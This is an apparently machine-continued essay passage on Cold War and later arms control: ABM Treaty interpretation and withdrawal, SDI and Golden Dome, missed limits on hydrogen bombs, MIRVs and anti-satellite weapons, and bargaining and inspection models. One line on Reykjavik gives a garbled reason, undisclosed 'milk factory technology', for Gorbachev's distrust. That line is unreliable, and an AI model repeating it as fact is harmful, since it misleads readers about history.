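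The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the broad reading, arguing that the treaty's text was ambiguous at best and treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. It objected that the narrow reading would prevent realistic tests of space-based rockets and of airborne sensors for tracking warheads. Rockets were an awkward example for this argument, because they resemble the interceptors of 1972 much more than they resemble a technology based on other physical principles.

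The negotiating record favours the narrow reading. Garthoff had proposed the word "currently" so that the definition would not be tied to existing components. Statement D would not have been redundant if Article V banned every space-based system, because it also covered lasers at fixed sites on land, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy. The best evidence for the broad reading is Soviet reluctance in late 1971, but by 26 January 1972 the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky was telling Garthoff that his side "accepted the American position on the subject entirely", as long as it appeared in a joint interpretation instead of the treaty. Reagan gave a more candid reason for moving to the broad reading when he said that the narrow one could hinder SDI.

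The new, broad reading had little practical effect. Secretary of State George Shultz said within days that it was legally correct but that SDI would keep to the narrow reading. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally restored it.

The Soviet government cared a great deal about these tests even though it doubted the system would work. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, reports that Soviet experts had concluded by 1985 that no defence could stop every missile. But some analysts feared that even a partial defence could weaken the Soviet deterrent, and that the research would widen America's lead in computing and sensors.

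At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in principle to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but only if SDI stayed in the laboratory. Reagan refused that condition and offered to share the technology instead. Gorbachev did not believe the offer, since the United States would not even share its milk factory technology.

The Soviets then looked for cheaper countermeasures, such as missiles that finished burning sooner and weapons to attack the orbiting interceptors. Gorbachev's advisers persuaded him that these would be enough. In 1987 he stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and in 1989 he dropped the same condition for talks on long-range ones.

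By then SDI's managers had chosen Brilliant Pebbles, a system of many small interceptors that would each find and ram a missile. They tested it three times between 1990 and 1992, and Bateman says officials judged all three tests at least partial failures. Clinton cut its funding in 1993.

### Withdrawal and Golden Dome

In the 1990s the United States and Russia argued mainly about defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed these defences but did not precisely distinguish them from strategic ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. Negotiators agreed on a distinction in 1997, but many in Congress thought this would only prolong an outdated treaty, and the agreements never took effect.

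President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence against countries such as North Korea and Iraq. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, complained in 2001 that under the treaty "anything you do that isn't ground-based" was a violation. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. Workers broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

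The Alaskan site held ground-based interceptors in a place that Article III didn't allow. The United States later built defences that Article V had banned, including a ship-based interceptor that shot down a target with the range of an intercontinental missile in November 2020. Article V also banned interceptors in orbit, but nobody put one there.

President Trump revived that idea in January 2025 with an executive order for a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include large numbers of space-based interceptors. Each would hit a missile in the first few minutes after the missile's launch, while its engine was still burning. No treaty now forbids these interceptors, because the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

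The order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower aim. By 2028 Golden Dome would combine existing systems to protect against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on US leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) adds that 12 contractors had passed a first round of interceptor ground tests and that flight tests would begin in 2027.

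The main problem is the number of interceptors needed. An interceptor in low orbit is rarely above an enemy missile's launch site, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. The analyst Todd Harrison, quoted by The Cipher Brief, calculates that it takes about 950 interceptors to keep one within range of a single missile, and some 9,500 to stop ten launched together. The Congressional Budget Office arrived at a similar ratio, with a fleet of 7,800 interceptors able to engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

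In the example of countries A and B, one extra warhead offset one interceptor, but if the interceptors are in orbit, one extra missile in a salvo could offset hundreds of them. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) find that the number of orbiting interceptors needed depends heavily on how long the enemy's missile burns, so the faster-burning missiles that Gorbachev threatened to build would make the ratio worse for the defender.

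The CBO estimated that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's estimate for the programme as he describes it is $185 billion over ten years. Congress has been reluctant to pay. The Republican-led Senate appropriations committee slashed the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill, Lawrence reported on 19 November 2026 in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The committee warned that relying on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, threatened the programme's success. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

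### Did the treaty prevent an arms race?

Supporters of the treaty can point out that for thirty years neither superpower built a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union never deployed more than the 100 interceptors it was allowed around Moscow. But it broke the treaty's rule on radars by building a large one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

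Even Moscow's small defence led Britain to spend about £1 billion in the 1970s on Chevaline, a project to fit its submarine missiles with decoys and other aids for getting past the interceptors. If a hundred interceptors that might not have worked could prompt that, a nationwide network might well have led the United States to add far more warheads than it did.

But the superpowers' offensive arsenals kept growing for about fifteen years after 1972, mostly because each missile could now carry several warheads. Smith had warned the Soviets that the United States might leave the treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Limiting defences had removed only one of the two governments' many reasons to build warheads.

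The argument that the treaty only froze weapons that did not work is strongest for Safeguard. Congress closed the one site the treaty let the United States keep, which suggests it saw little value in the system. The argument also looks strong for orbiting interceptors, which no country has deployed in the 24 years since the treaty ended. Cost and physics seem to have prevented their deployment at least as effectively as Article V did.

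The treaty probably made more difference to systems between these extremes. The United States began building in Alaska within days of leaving the treaty and later put strategic defences on ships. Some of the delay was technical, since the sensors and computers of the 1970s were much worse, but Bush would not have left a treaty that placed no limits on his plans. Article V also restrained testing during SDI, when a popular president wanted the weapons and had billions of dollars to spend on them.

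Events after 2002 give only mixed support to the idea that missile defences lead rivals to build more offensive weapons. The day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons and blamed them on the American withdrawal. Yet both countries kept cutting their deployed warheads for more than a decade after 2002, perhaps because the American system had only a few dozen interceptors and Russia could easily overwhelm it.

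Scharre and Lamberth observe that some arms control agreements last only until technology or politics changes. The ABM Treaty ended mostly because politics changed. By 2001 the American government was less worried about an arms race with Moscow than about a few missiles from a smaller country, and a defence too weak to stop the Soviet arsenal looked good enough to stop those.

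## How did states lose the chance to limit hydrogen bombs, multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons?

The superpowers agreed to keep missiles off the seabed but missed chances to limit weapons that mattered much more. In 1952, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, American officials considered a ban on such tests. The two governments discussed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, and held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. None of these efforts produced an agreement.

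### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and its power has no fixed upper limit. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, several American physicists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The main scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met that October and hoped that nobody would build one. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

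McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the pledge amounted to a test ban. Nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and other countries could detect the explosion from debris in the air, as the Americans had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. A ban would therefore not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin would never have allowed.

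Bundy found no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea of a mutual ban. On 31 January 1950 President Truman spent seven minutes with the three officials advising him on the decision. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they nodded he said that the United States had no choice. Nobody had given him the option of a mutual ban, so the question he faced was whether to give up the bomb alone, and Bundy thinks he answered it correctly.

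At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb either. In the original design an atomic bomb heated the hydrogen fuel, but calculations in 1950 suggested that the fuel would lose heat too quickly to keep burning. The design also needed large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make instead of material for atomic bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs.

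In March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better method, which used X-rays from the atomic bomb to compress the fuel. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet". Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, joined the work. For the next twenty months the design was clear enough for a treaty to define the weapon, but no country had shown that it worked.

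### Bush's proposal

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Bundy soon became its secretary. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. The first hydrogen bomb test was due that autumn.

The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that Bush raised a test ban on 6 May, though only as an illustration. The United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, and would learn without inspections whether Moscow kept its word. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, doubted its usefulness because the United States was telling the United Nations that any disarmament had to begin with disclosure and inspection. An agreement without them would suggest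 that they were unnecessary.

By September the panel had turned the illustration into a written case for postponing the test. The panel argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and give them debris to study. It added that the United States and its allies had more targets worth hitting with a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did, and that the United States could safely wait because it had a large lead in atomic bombs. Bush told Acheson that it was wrong to hold the test days before a presidential election and leave the winner to deal with the results.

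Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued against the proposal. He thought the Soviets could use a ban to catch up and then break it by testing. Detection from outside the Soviet Union might not always work, he argued, and Moscow would refuse inspections if they became necessary. Nitze also hoped that an American lead would frighten the Soviets into a disarmament agreement. In October Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett rejected the proposal, which Truman never saw, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

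The proposal came too late to find allies. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting defense secretary, had asked for a new review of the program because recent developments were "so significant". Supporters of the bomb had lobbied Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer as an AEC adviser, and one of them, the chemist Kenneth Pitzer, had told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Oppenheimer left the AEC's advisory committee in June along with two other critics, including James Conant, who wrote in his diary that he was leaving "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

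Truman wanted to delay the test to keep it out of the election campaign, Galison and Bernstein write, but AEC advisers considered even a brief postponement too wasteful. The test went ahead on 1 November 1952, when the United States exploded the device, called Mike, at Eniwetok in the Pacific. It yielded 10 megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. At around 80 tons, Mike was too heavy for any bomber to carry, but the test showed that the design worked.

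After the Mike test, a test ban would have left the United States with a proven hydrogen bomb design and the Soviet Union without one. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953. In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb that an aircraft could carry, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. President Eisenhower complained that the world would go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and considered a joint halt to testing. He dropped the idea in June on the advice of the AEC's chairman, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

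### Would Moscow have agreed?

Barton Bernstein's detailed study of the 1952 proposal is subtitled "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?" His evidence comes mainly from the American side, where the proposal had almost no support and Truman would very probably have rejected it. No American presented it to the Soviet government, so historians have to infer how Stalin would have replied.

Stalin's conduct after the war suggests he would have refused to limit hydrogen bombs. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway describes a policy that Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness", under which Stalin avoided compromise because he feared that looking weak would invite more American pressure. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness,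 and carried on regardless.

Sakharov, however, was describing a United States that stopped on its own. Under Bush's proposal, the United States would have been free to test as soon as the Soviet Union did. Because the United States was ahead, Stalin would have gained time by agreeing, and his scientists could have continued their theoretical work after he signed. That would not have troubled Bundy, who wanted a ban that allowed such work, but it was what Nitze feared.

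Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States would have been safe even if the Soviets had cheated on a ban on hydrogen bombs. If it had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, it would still have had time to build an equivalent bomb. It also had a substitute that the ban would have allowed. King, a pure atomic bomb tested two weeks after Mike, was forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Bundy found York's technical argument convincing but thought no president could have survived the political damage of a Soviet breakthrough.

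Scholars also disagree about how much Mike helped the Soviets. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that Mike's fallout may have revealed the essential secret that the fuel had burned under strong compression. British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Other historians think Soviet equipment was not good enough in 1952 to collect and analyse the evidence. Either way, Soviet scientists learned from the size of the explosion that there was a much more powerful design than the one they were about to test.

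Stalin would probably have refused a ban. The case for postponement is stronger, because both countries had new leaders within five months of the Mike test. Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and Stalin died in March. A year later the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that another world war would mean the end of world civilisation. But there is no evidence that he would have stopped the August 1953 test, which came only months after he took office. Bundy complains that nobody tried to reach an agreement, but does not claim that any Soviet leader would have accepted one.

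### Missiles with several warheads

Most American and Soviet missiles of the early 1960s carried one warhead. Some later ones scattered three around a single target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can hit several targets far apart. Its main engines launch a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. Above the atmosphere, the bus turns, adjusts its speed and releases a warhead, then changes course and releases the next.

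Putting multiple warheads on each missile (MIRVs) made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, it uses two missiles to destroy one, so attacking leaves it worse off. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five missiles with one. A government that fears such an attack may decide to launch its own missiles before the attack can destroy them.

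The United States developed MIRVs partly to get past Soviet missile defences and partly to cover more targets without building more missiles. Officials reviewed and changed the programme several times between 1962 and 1966. York blamed technological momentum for the weapon, but Milton Leitenberg, in *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, finds that government leaders wanted it for military and political reasons and made every decision in secret, including the decision to buy it. By the time Congress could debate MIRVs openly, the services had built them into their plans.

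On 16 August 1968 the United States made its first test flights of two missiles designed to carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce arms talks, but four days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and President Johnson called off the announcement. The talks did not open until November 1969, and the United States kept testing in the meantime.

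### Why the tests mattered

Tests of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) are hard to hide. The bus, the stage that carries the warheads, has to release them one after another on different paths, and radars and ships near the impact area can track them as they fall. The missile also radios data to its engineers during the flight, and other countries can pick up the signal. No military would trust such a complicated system without many test flights, so a test ban would have stopped MIRVs early, and each side could have checked the other's compliance from outside its territory.

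Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone. Once a government had tested MIRVs, it could promise to deploy only single warheads and later install the MIRVs anyway, and the other side would need inspectors to find out.

Even tests could be ambiguous. From August 1968 the Soviet Union tested its large SS-9 missile with three warheads. The Pentagon suspected that the missile could aim them separately, while CIA analysts correctly thought they fell in a group. To prevent disputes between the two governments over such flights, a test ban would have had to cover every missile with more than one warhead.

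Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, campaigned in 1969 to stop tests of multiple warheads before they had gone too far. President Nixon said that June that he might consider a joint moratorium with the Soviet Union as part of an agreement, but he would not stop testing alone. On 9 April 1970 the Senate passed Brooke's resolution by 72 votes to 6. The resolution had by then been broadened to ask Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive, but it did not bind him. A month earlier, the Air Force had told Congress that the first Minuteman III missiles, which carried multiple warheads, would go into their silos in June.

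### Two proposals that could not meet

The strategic arms talks resumed in Vienna later in April 1970. The United States proposed to ban both the testing and the deployment of MIRVs, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed to ban their production and deployment but to allow tests.

Each government had asked for terms that suited it. The Soviets had not yet tested a MIRV, so the American plan would have stopped them from learning how to build one while the Americans kept what they had already learned. The Soviet plan would have let the Soviets catch up, and it relied on promises about factories and silos that the United States could not check.

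The demand for inspectors made a Soviet refusal nearly certain. American officials defended it by saying that only inspectors could check a deployment ban, but a test ban did not need them. Garthoff later argued that the White House had included the demand knowing that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger and Nixon were also reluctant because the Joint Chiefs wanted MIRVs and the Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the United States. In August the Americans presented a new proposal that did not cover MIRVs.

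The first Minuteman IIIs had entered service in June, and Poseidon went to sea the following March. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, so those silos held 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The ABM Treaty of 1972 had removed much of the need to overwhelm Soviet defences, but deployment continued.

The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Its missiles were bigger than American ones, and the largest eventually carried ten warheads. American officials worried for much of the next decade that they could destroy the Minuteman force. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

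Nobody proposed a test ban before August 1968, so it is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one then. By 1970, a ban would have required it to accept being behind the United States for good. It is also uncertain whether the American tests had already gone too far when the Senate voted. Brooke's supporters thought an incomplete programme could still be stopped, but the Soviets had to assume that the Americans already knew enough.

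Negotiators later worked around part of the verification problem. The unratified SALT II agreement of 1979 counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. This allowed the two sides to cap the number of such missiles without inspecting them, but it still permitted MIRVs. The two sides could not count the warheads on individual missiles until the inspections under the 1991 START treaty.

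### Weapons against satellites

The anti-satellite weapons of the 1970s were already past the first stages of development. In the 1960s the United States had kept a few nuclear-armed rockets in the Pacific that could attack satellites. Leitenberg describes these rockets as extremely limited, and says the government kept the tests secret to avoid putting its own satellites at risk. The Soviet Union had developed a spacecraft that approached its target over one or two orbits and exploded beside it. It resumed testing in 1976 after a pause of more than four years.

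President Ford's administration responded with plans for a small new missile that an F-15 fighter would launch to destroy a satellite by ramming it. President Carter kept the programme but offered talks. His officials thought the missile would give Moscow a reason to negotiate and would be available if the talks failed. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, had helped cancel more ambitious anti-satellite projects as a Pentagon official in the 1960s.

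The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979. The Americans wanted to stop the tests and eventually have the Soviets dismantle their system. The delegations also discussed smaller steps, such as a temporary test moratorium and a promise not to attack each other's satellites. The Soviet Union did not test its interceptor during the talks.

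The Soviets wanted the treaty to restrict the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, because it could in principle pull a satellite out of orbit. They also wanted to keep the right to act against satellites they judged hostile, and would not protect the satellites of third countries, including China and America's allies. The Americans were divided among themselves, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to attack the Soviet satellites that tracked American warships.

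Limits on anti-satellite weapons were harder to verify than limits on MIRVs. Radars could detect a Soviet interceptor closing on its target, but a country might need only a handful of weapons to destroy its enemy's most important satellites, so even slight cheating would matter. An F-15 carrying the new missile would also look much like any other F-15.

The two sides expected to meet again after June 1979 but never set a date. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II. The satellite talks never resumed, and the Soviet Union tested its interceptor again in April 1980. In 1984 President Reagan told Congress that his administration had found no comprehensive ban that it could verify and that served American interests. By then he also had a missile defence programme, which a ban could have restricted because a weapon that can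 hit a warhead in space can usually hit a satellite.

### Moratoria without a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union then stopped testing anti-satellite weapons without an agreement. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put such weapons in space as long as other countries also refrained. On 13 September 1985 the United States destroyed one of its old research satellites with a missile fired from an F-15. Three months later Congress prohibited further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests, and in 1988 the Pentagon cancelled the weapon.

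For more than twenty years after the F-15 test, no country shot down a satellite from the ground, the sea or the air. China ended this restraint in January 2007 by destroying one of its own weather satellites, which left more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. In February 2008 the United States hit a failing satellite with a ship-based missile defence interceptor that engineers had modified for the task within weeks. India destroyed a satellite in 2019, and Russia destroyed one in November 2021, forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter from the debris.

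In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. More than thirty other countries made the same promise, and that December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that had destroyed satellites this way, had not made the promise. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

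The 2022 pledge covers tests that create debris but does not stop anyone from owning the missiles. It also does not cover jamming, lasers or spacecraft that attack from a nearby orbit. The ban on weapons in space that Russia and China favour would not restrict their ground-based missiles. Ford, a former senior American arms control official, calls some of their space proposals "disingenuous hokum".

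In 2026 there is still no treaty against anti-satellite weapons, apart from the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which American officials accuse Russia of preparing to break. An agreement would also have to deal with missile defence, because the interceptors that the United States is developing for Golden Dome could probably hit satellites in low orbit. Testing them against missiles would reveal little about how well they could hit satellites.

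### How the opportunities closed

Six causes recur in the three cases, though with very different force.

| Cause | Hydrogen bomb | Multiple warheads | Anti-satellite weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive test | Mike, November 1952 | A series of flights from August 1968, with no single decisive one | None; both sides had tested earlier weapons before the talks |
| Loss of verifiability | Minor; later tests remained easy to detect | Central; tested warheads could be hidden inside missiles | Important; few weapons were needed and other systems could do the job |
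| One side's lead | American | American | Soviet in tested interceptors, American in newer technology |
| Use as a bargaining chip | Nitze's hope that a lead would bring concessions | Disputed | Deliberate American policy |
| Domestic commitments | Strong | Strong | Moderate in 1979, stronger under Reagan |
| Worsening relations | Already very bad | Delayed the talks by more than a year | Ended the talks |

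The hydrogen bomb was the only case in which a single test ended the chance to set limits, because one explosion settled whether the weapon would work. Multiple warheads (MIRVs) became reliable gradually, so states had more time to stop, but nobody could say exactly when that time ran out. The 1899 balloon ban had lapsed without any decisive test, as airships slowly became useful.

A technological lead gave governments reasons both to accept limits and to refuse them. The hydrogen bomb fits poorly with Canfil's argument that a leading state accepts limits when it expects to be overtaken. Lewis Strauss, the AEC commissioner who first pressed for the bomb, never believed that the United States had a safe lead, and concluded that it had to move faster. Nixon's officials knew that the Soviets would eventually catch up on multiple warheads (MIRVs), but valued the advantage the United States would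 have until then.

The evidence on bargaining chips is the most disputed. Nitze's expectation about the hydrogen bomb was wrong for at least a decade, since the first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in 1963 and left both arsenals intact. Nixon's supporters said that stopping MIRVs unilaterally would give up a bargaining chip, but his administration dropped MIRVs from its offer within four months. Whether it ever meant to trade them depends largely on whether Garthoff was right about the demand for inspectors. The F-15 missile was the weapon most sincerely meant as a bargaining chip, and it may have contributed to the Soviet pause in testing, though Moscow could also have paused just to help the talks.

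Domestic commitments are easier to document because the memos, contracts and records of deployment dates survive. These commitments affected who gave advice as well as what they advised. By the summer of 1952 a scientist could lose his position for opposing the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance partly because he had opposed it.

Poor relations between the superpowers only partly explain these failures. Relations were improving in 1970, when the MIRV proposals failed. The invasion of Afghanistan stopped the satellite talks in 1979, but three rounds had already left disputes over the shuttle, hostile satellites and third countries' satellites unresolved.

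## Why do states seldom restrict weapons they do not yet have?

Arms control of any kind is rare, although it could save governments a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In principle, rivals could negotiate the result an arms race would produce and avoid paying for the race.

Agreements on weapons that nobody has built are rarer still. Canfil considers governments' inability to foresee the harm an incomplete explanation, because a few early agreements show that foresight is possible. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 also had a fair idea of what it would do. Political scientists and lawyers have offered several other explanations, which differ on which weapons states are likely to restrict early.

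### Leaders learn too late that rivals are close

Canfil's explanation starts with secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work so that others can't copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how far behind they are. A leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept limits, and by the time it learns that a rival is catching up, the weapon is usually emerging or already deployed. In Canfil's formal model of this process, the leading country gets drawn into a race it cannot win.

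An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Canfil's model, shows how secrecy delays agreement. Suppose the leading country values a lasting lead at 10, a race with its rival at −6, and a ban at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival matches it, going ahead is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 10 − 16*p*. The leader therefore prefers the ban only if it thinks the chance of being matched is above 10/16, or 62.5%.

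Now suppose the true chance is 80%. A leader that knew this would expect to lose 2.8 by going ahead, and would want a ban. But the rival hides its laboratories, and the leader's intelligence agencies estimate the chance at 30%. Going ahead then looks worth 5.2, so the leader builds and deploys the weapon. A few years later, its spies discover the rival's progress, and the leader raises its estimate to 80%. It now wants an agreement for the first time, but the agreement would have to cover a weapon already in service.

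By that time the ban may also have become less attractive. If scrapping the weapon and overruling its supporters would lower the leader's payoff by 3, the leader prefers a ban only when the chance of being matched is above 13/16, or about 81%, so at 80% it keeps the weapon.

This is why Canfil expects early agreements mainly from states that are ahead but think their lead will be short. The American response to Soviet weather research fits that pattern, but the decision to build the hydrogen bomb does not.

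The example leaves out a danger that worried Paul Nitze in 1952, that the rival would use a ban to catch up and then break it. Suppose the leader sees a 20% chance that the rival will cheat and get the weapon alone, an outcome the leader values at −20. The expected value of the ban is now −4, and the leader prefers it only if the chance of being matched is above 14/16, or 87.5%. A government that expects to lose its lead can therefore still reasonably refuse a ban it cannot verify.

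Some theorists have modelled a different bargain, in which the leader shares part of its technology and the rival holds back from the most dangerous work. In their model, whether the bargain can work depends on how far behind the rival is, and sometimes the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The rival also has to believe the offer, and Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

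A leading state may also want an agreement to stay ahead. Peczeli (2024) argues that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages, and that this is a useful way to think about emerging technologies. On this view, a leading state might propose limits quite early, as long as they hurt its rival more. Getting the rival to sign is difficult, as the failed 1970 proposals on multiple warheads showed.

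### Inspections can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can address the fear of cheating, which many people think is why states avoid arms control. If inspectors would quickly catch any violation, neither side has to trust the other. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

Their model has two countries, one that could build a weapon and one that watches it. Under a deal, the watching country offers better terms in their other disputes, and withdraws them if it catches the first country cheating. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first country keeps the deal if

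(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the cheating country loses when the deal collapses, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Success also counts as detection, because the model assumes everyone notices a finished weapon.

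These values are again illustrative: S is 5, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching country must be able to detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If that chance rises to 15%, it must be able to detect about 65% of them. A weapon that a country can finish quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the country being monitored has to open itself up, and beyond some point its rival learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or outbuilding that country than by keeping the deal. If preventing cheating requires more monitoring than that, no agreement is possible. But if inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, the two countries in the model could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon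 was.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden such work before, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. That conclusion contributed to the 2003 war.

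Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on German forces without inspections. The same powers still managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This figure shows that the races were important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better monitoring could have prevented.

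For a weapon still in development, the theory predicts limits on activities that outsiders can see. American officials drew roughly this line in the ABM Treaty, separating flight tests from laboratory experiments, which outsiders usually can't see. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. The plants that produce bomb material are large and few, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, takes little space and could happen at any of many military bases.

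The model is less useful before anyone knows what a weapon can do, because it assumes both countries know how likely a secret effort is to succeed and how much the weapon would help in a war. In 1899 Captain Mahan opposed the ban on gas shells because nobody knew how much the shells would help in a war. The model also leaves out weapons that a country would not build even without a deal, which is reasonable because no deal is needed. But states do sign treaties about such weapons, and the Seabed Treaty was probably one.

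Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks scholars should ask why adversaries negotiate before asking how they could enforce an agreement. The hydrogen bomb shows why this order matters. Washington never proposed a test ban, even though a ban would not have needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman could answer that Soviet scientists would have prepared a bomb in secret and tested it at the last moment, so detection would have come too late. But monitoring was only one of the American objections.

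### Civilian technology can hide a weapon

States find it harder to agree on inspections when a weapon resembles civilian equipment. Almost all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states limit some weapons and not others. A more recent theory divides dual use into two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, which determines how much checking an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

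The political scientists who proposed the theory tested it on 24 weapon technologies. They split some of these by period because the technology had changed, which gave 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Breadth of use | Prospects for an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best | Satellites until 1970; long-range rockets since then |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Modest; states need inspectors and can tolerate them | Nuclear technology |
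| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Modest; states use their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | Warships, aircraft, laser weapons |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Worst | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

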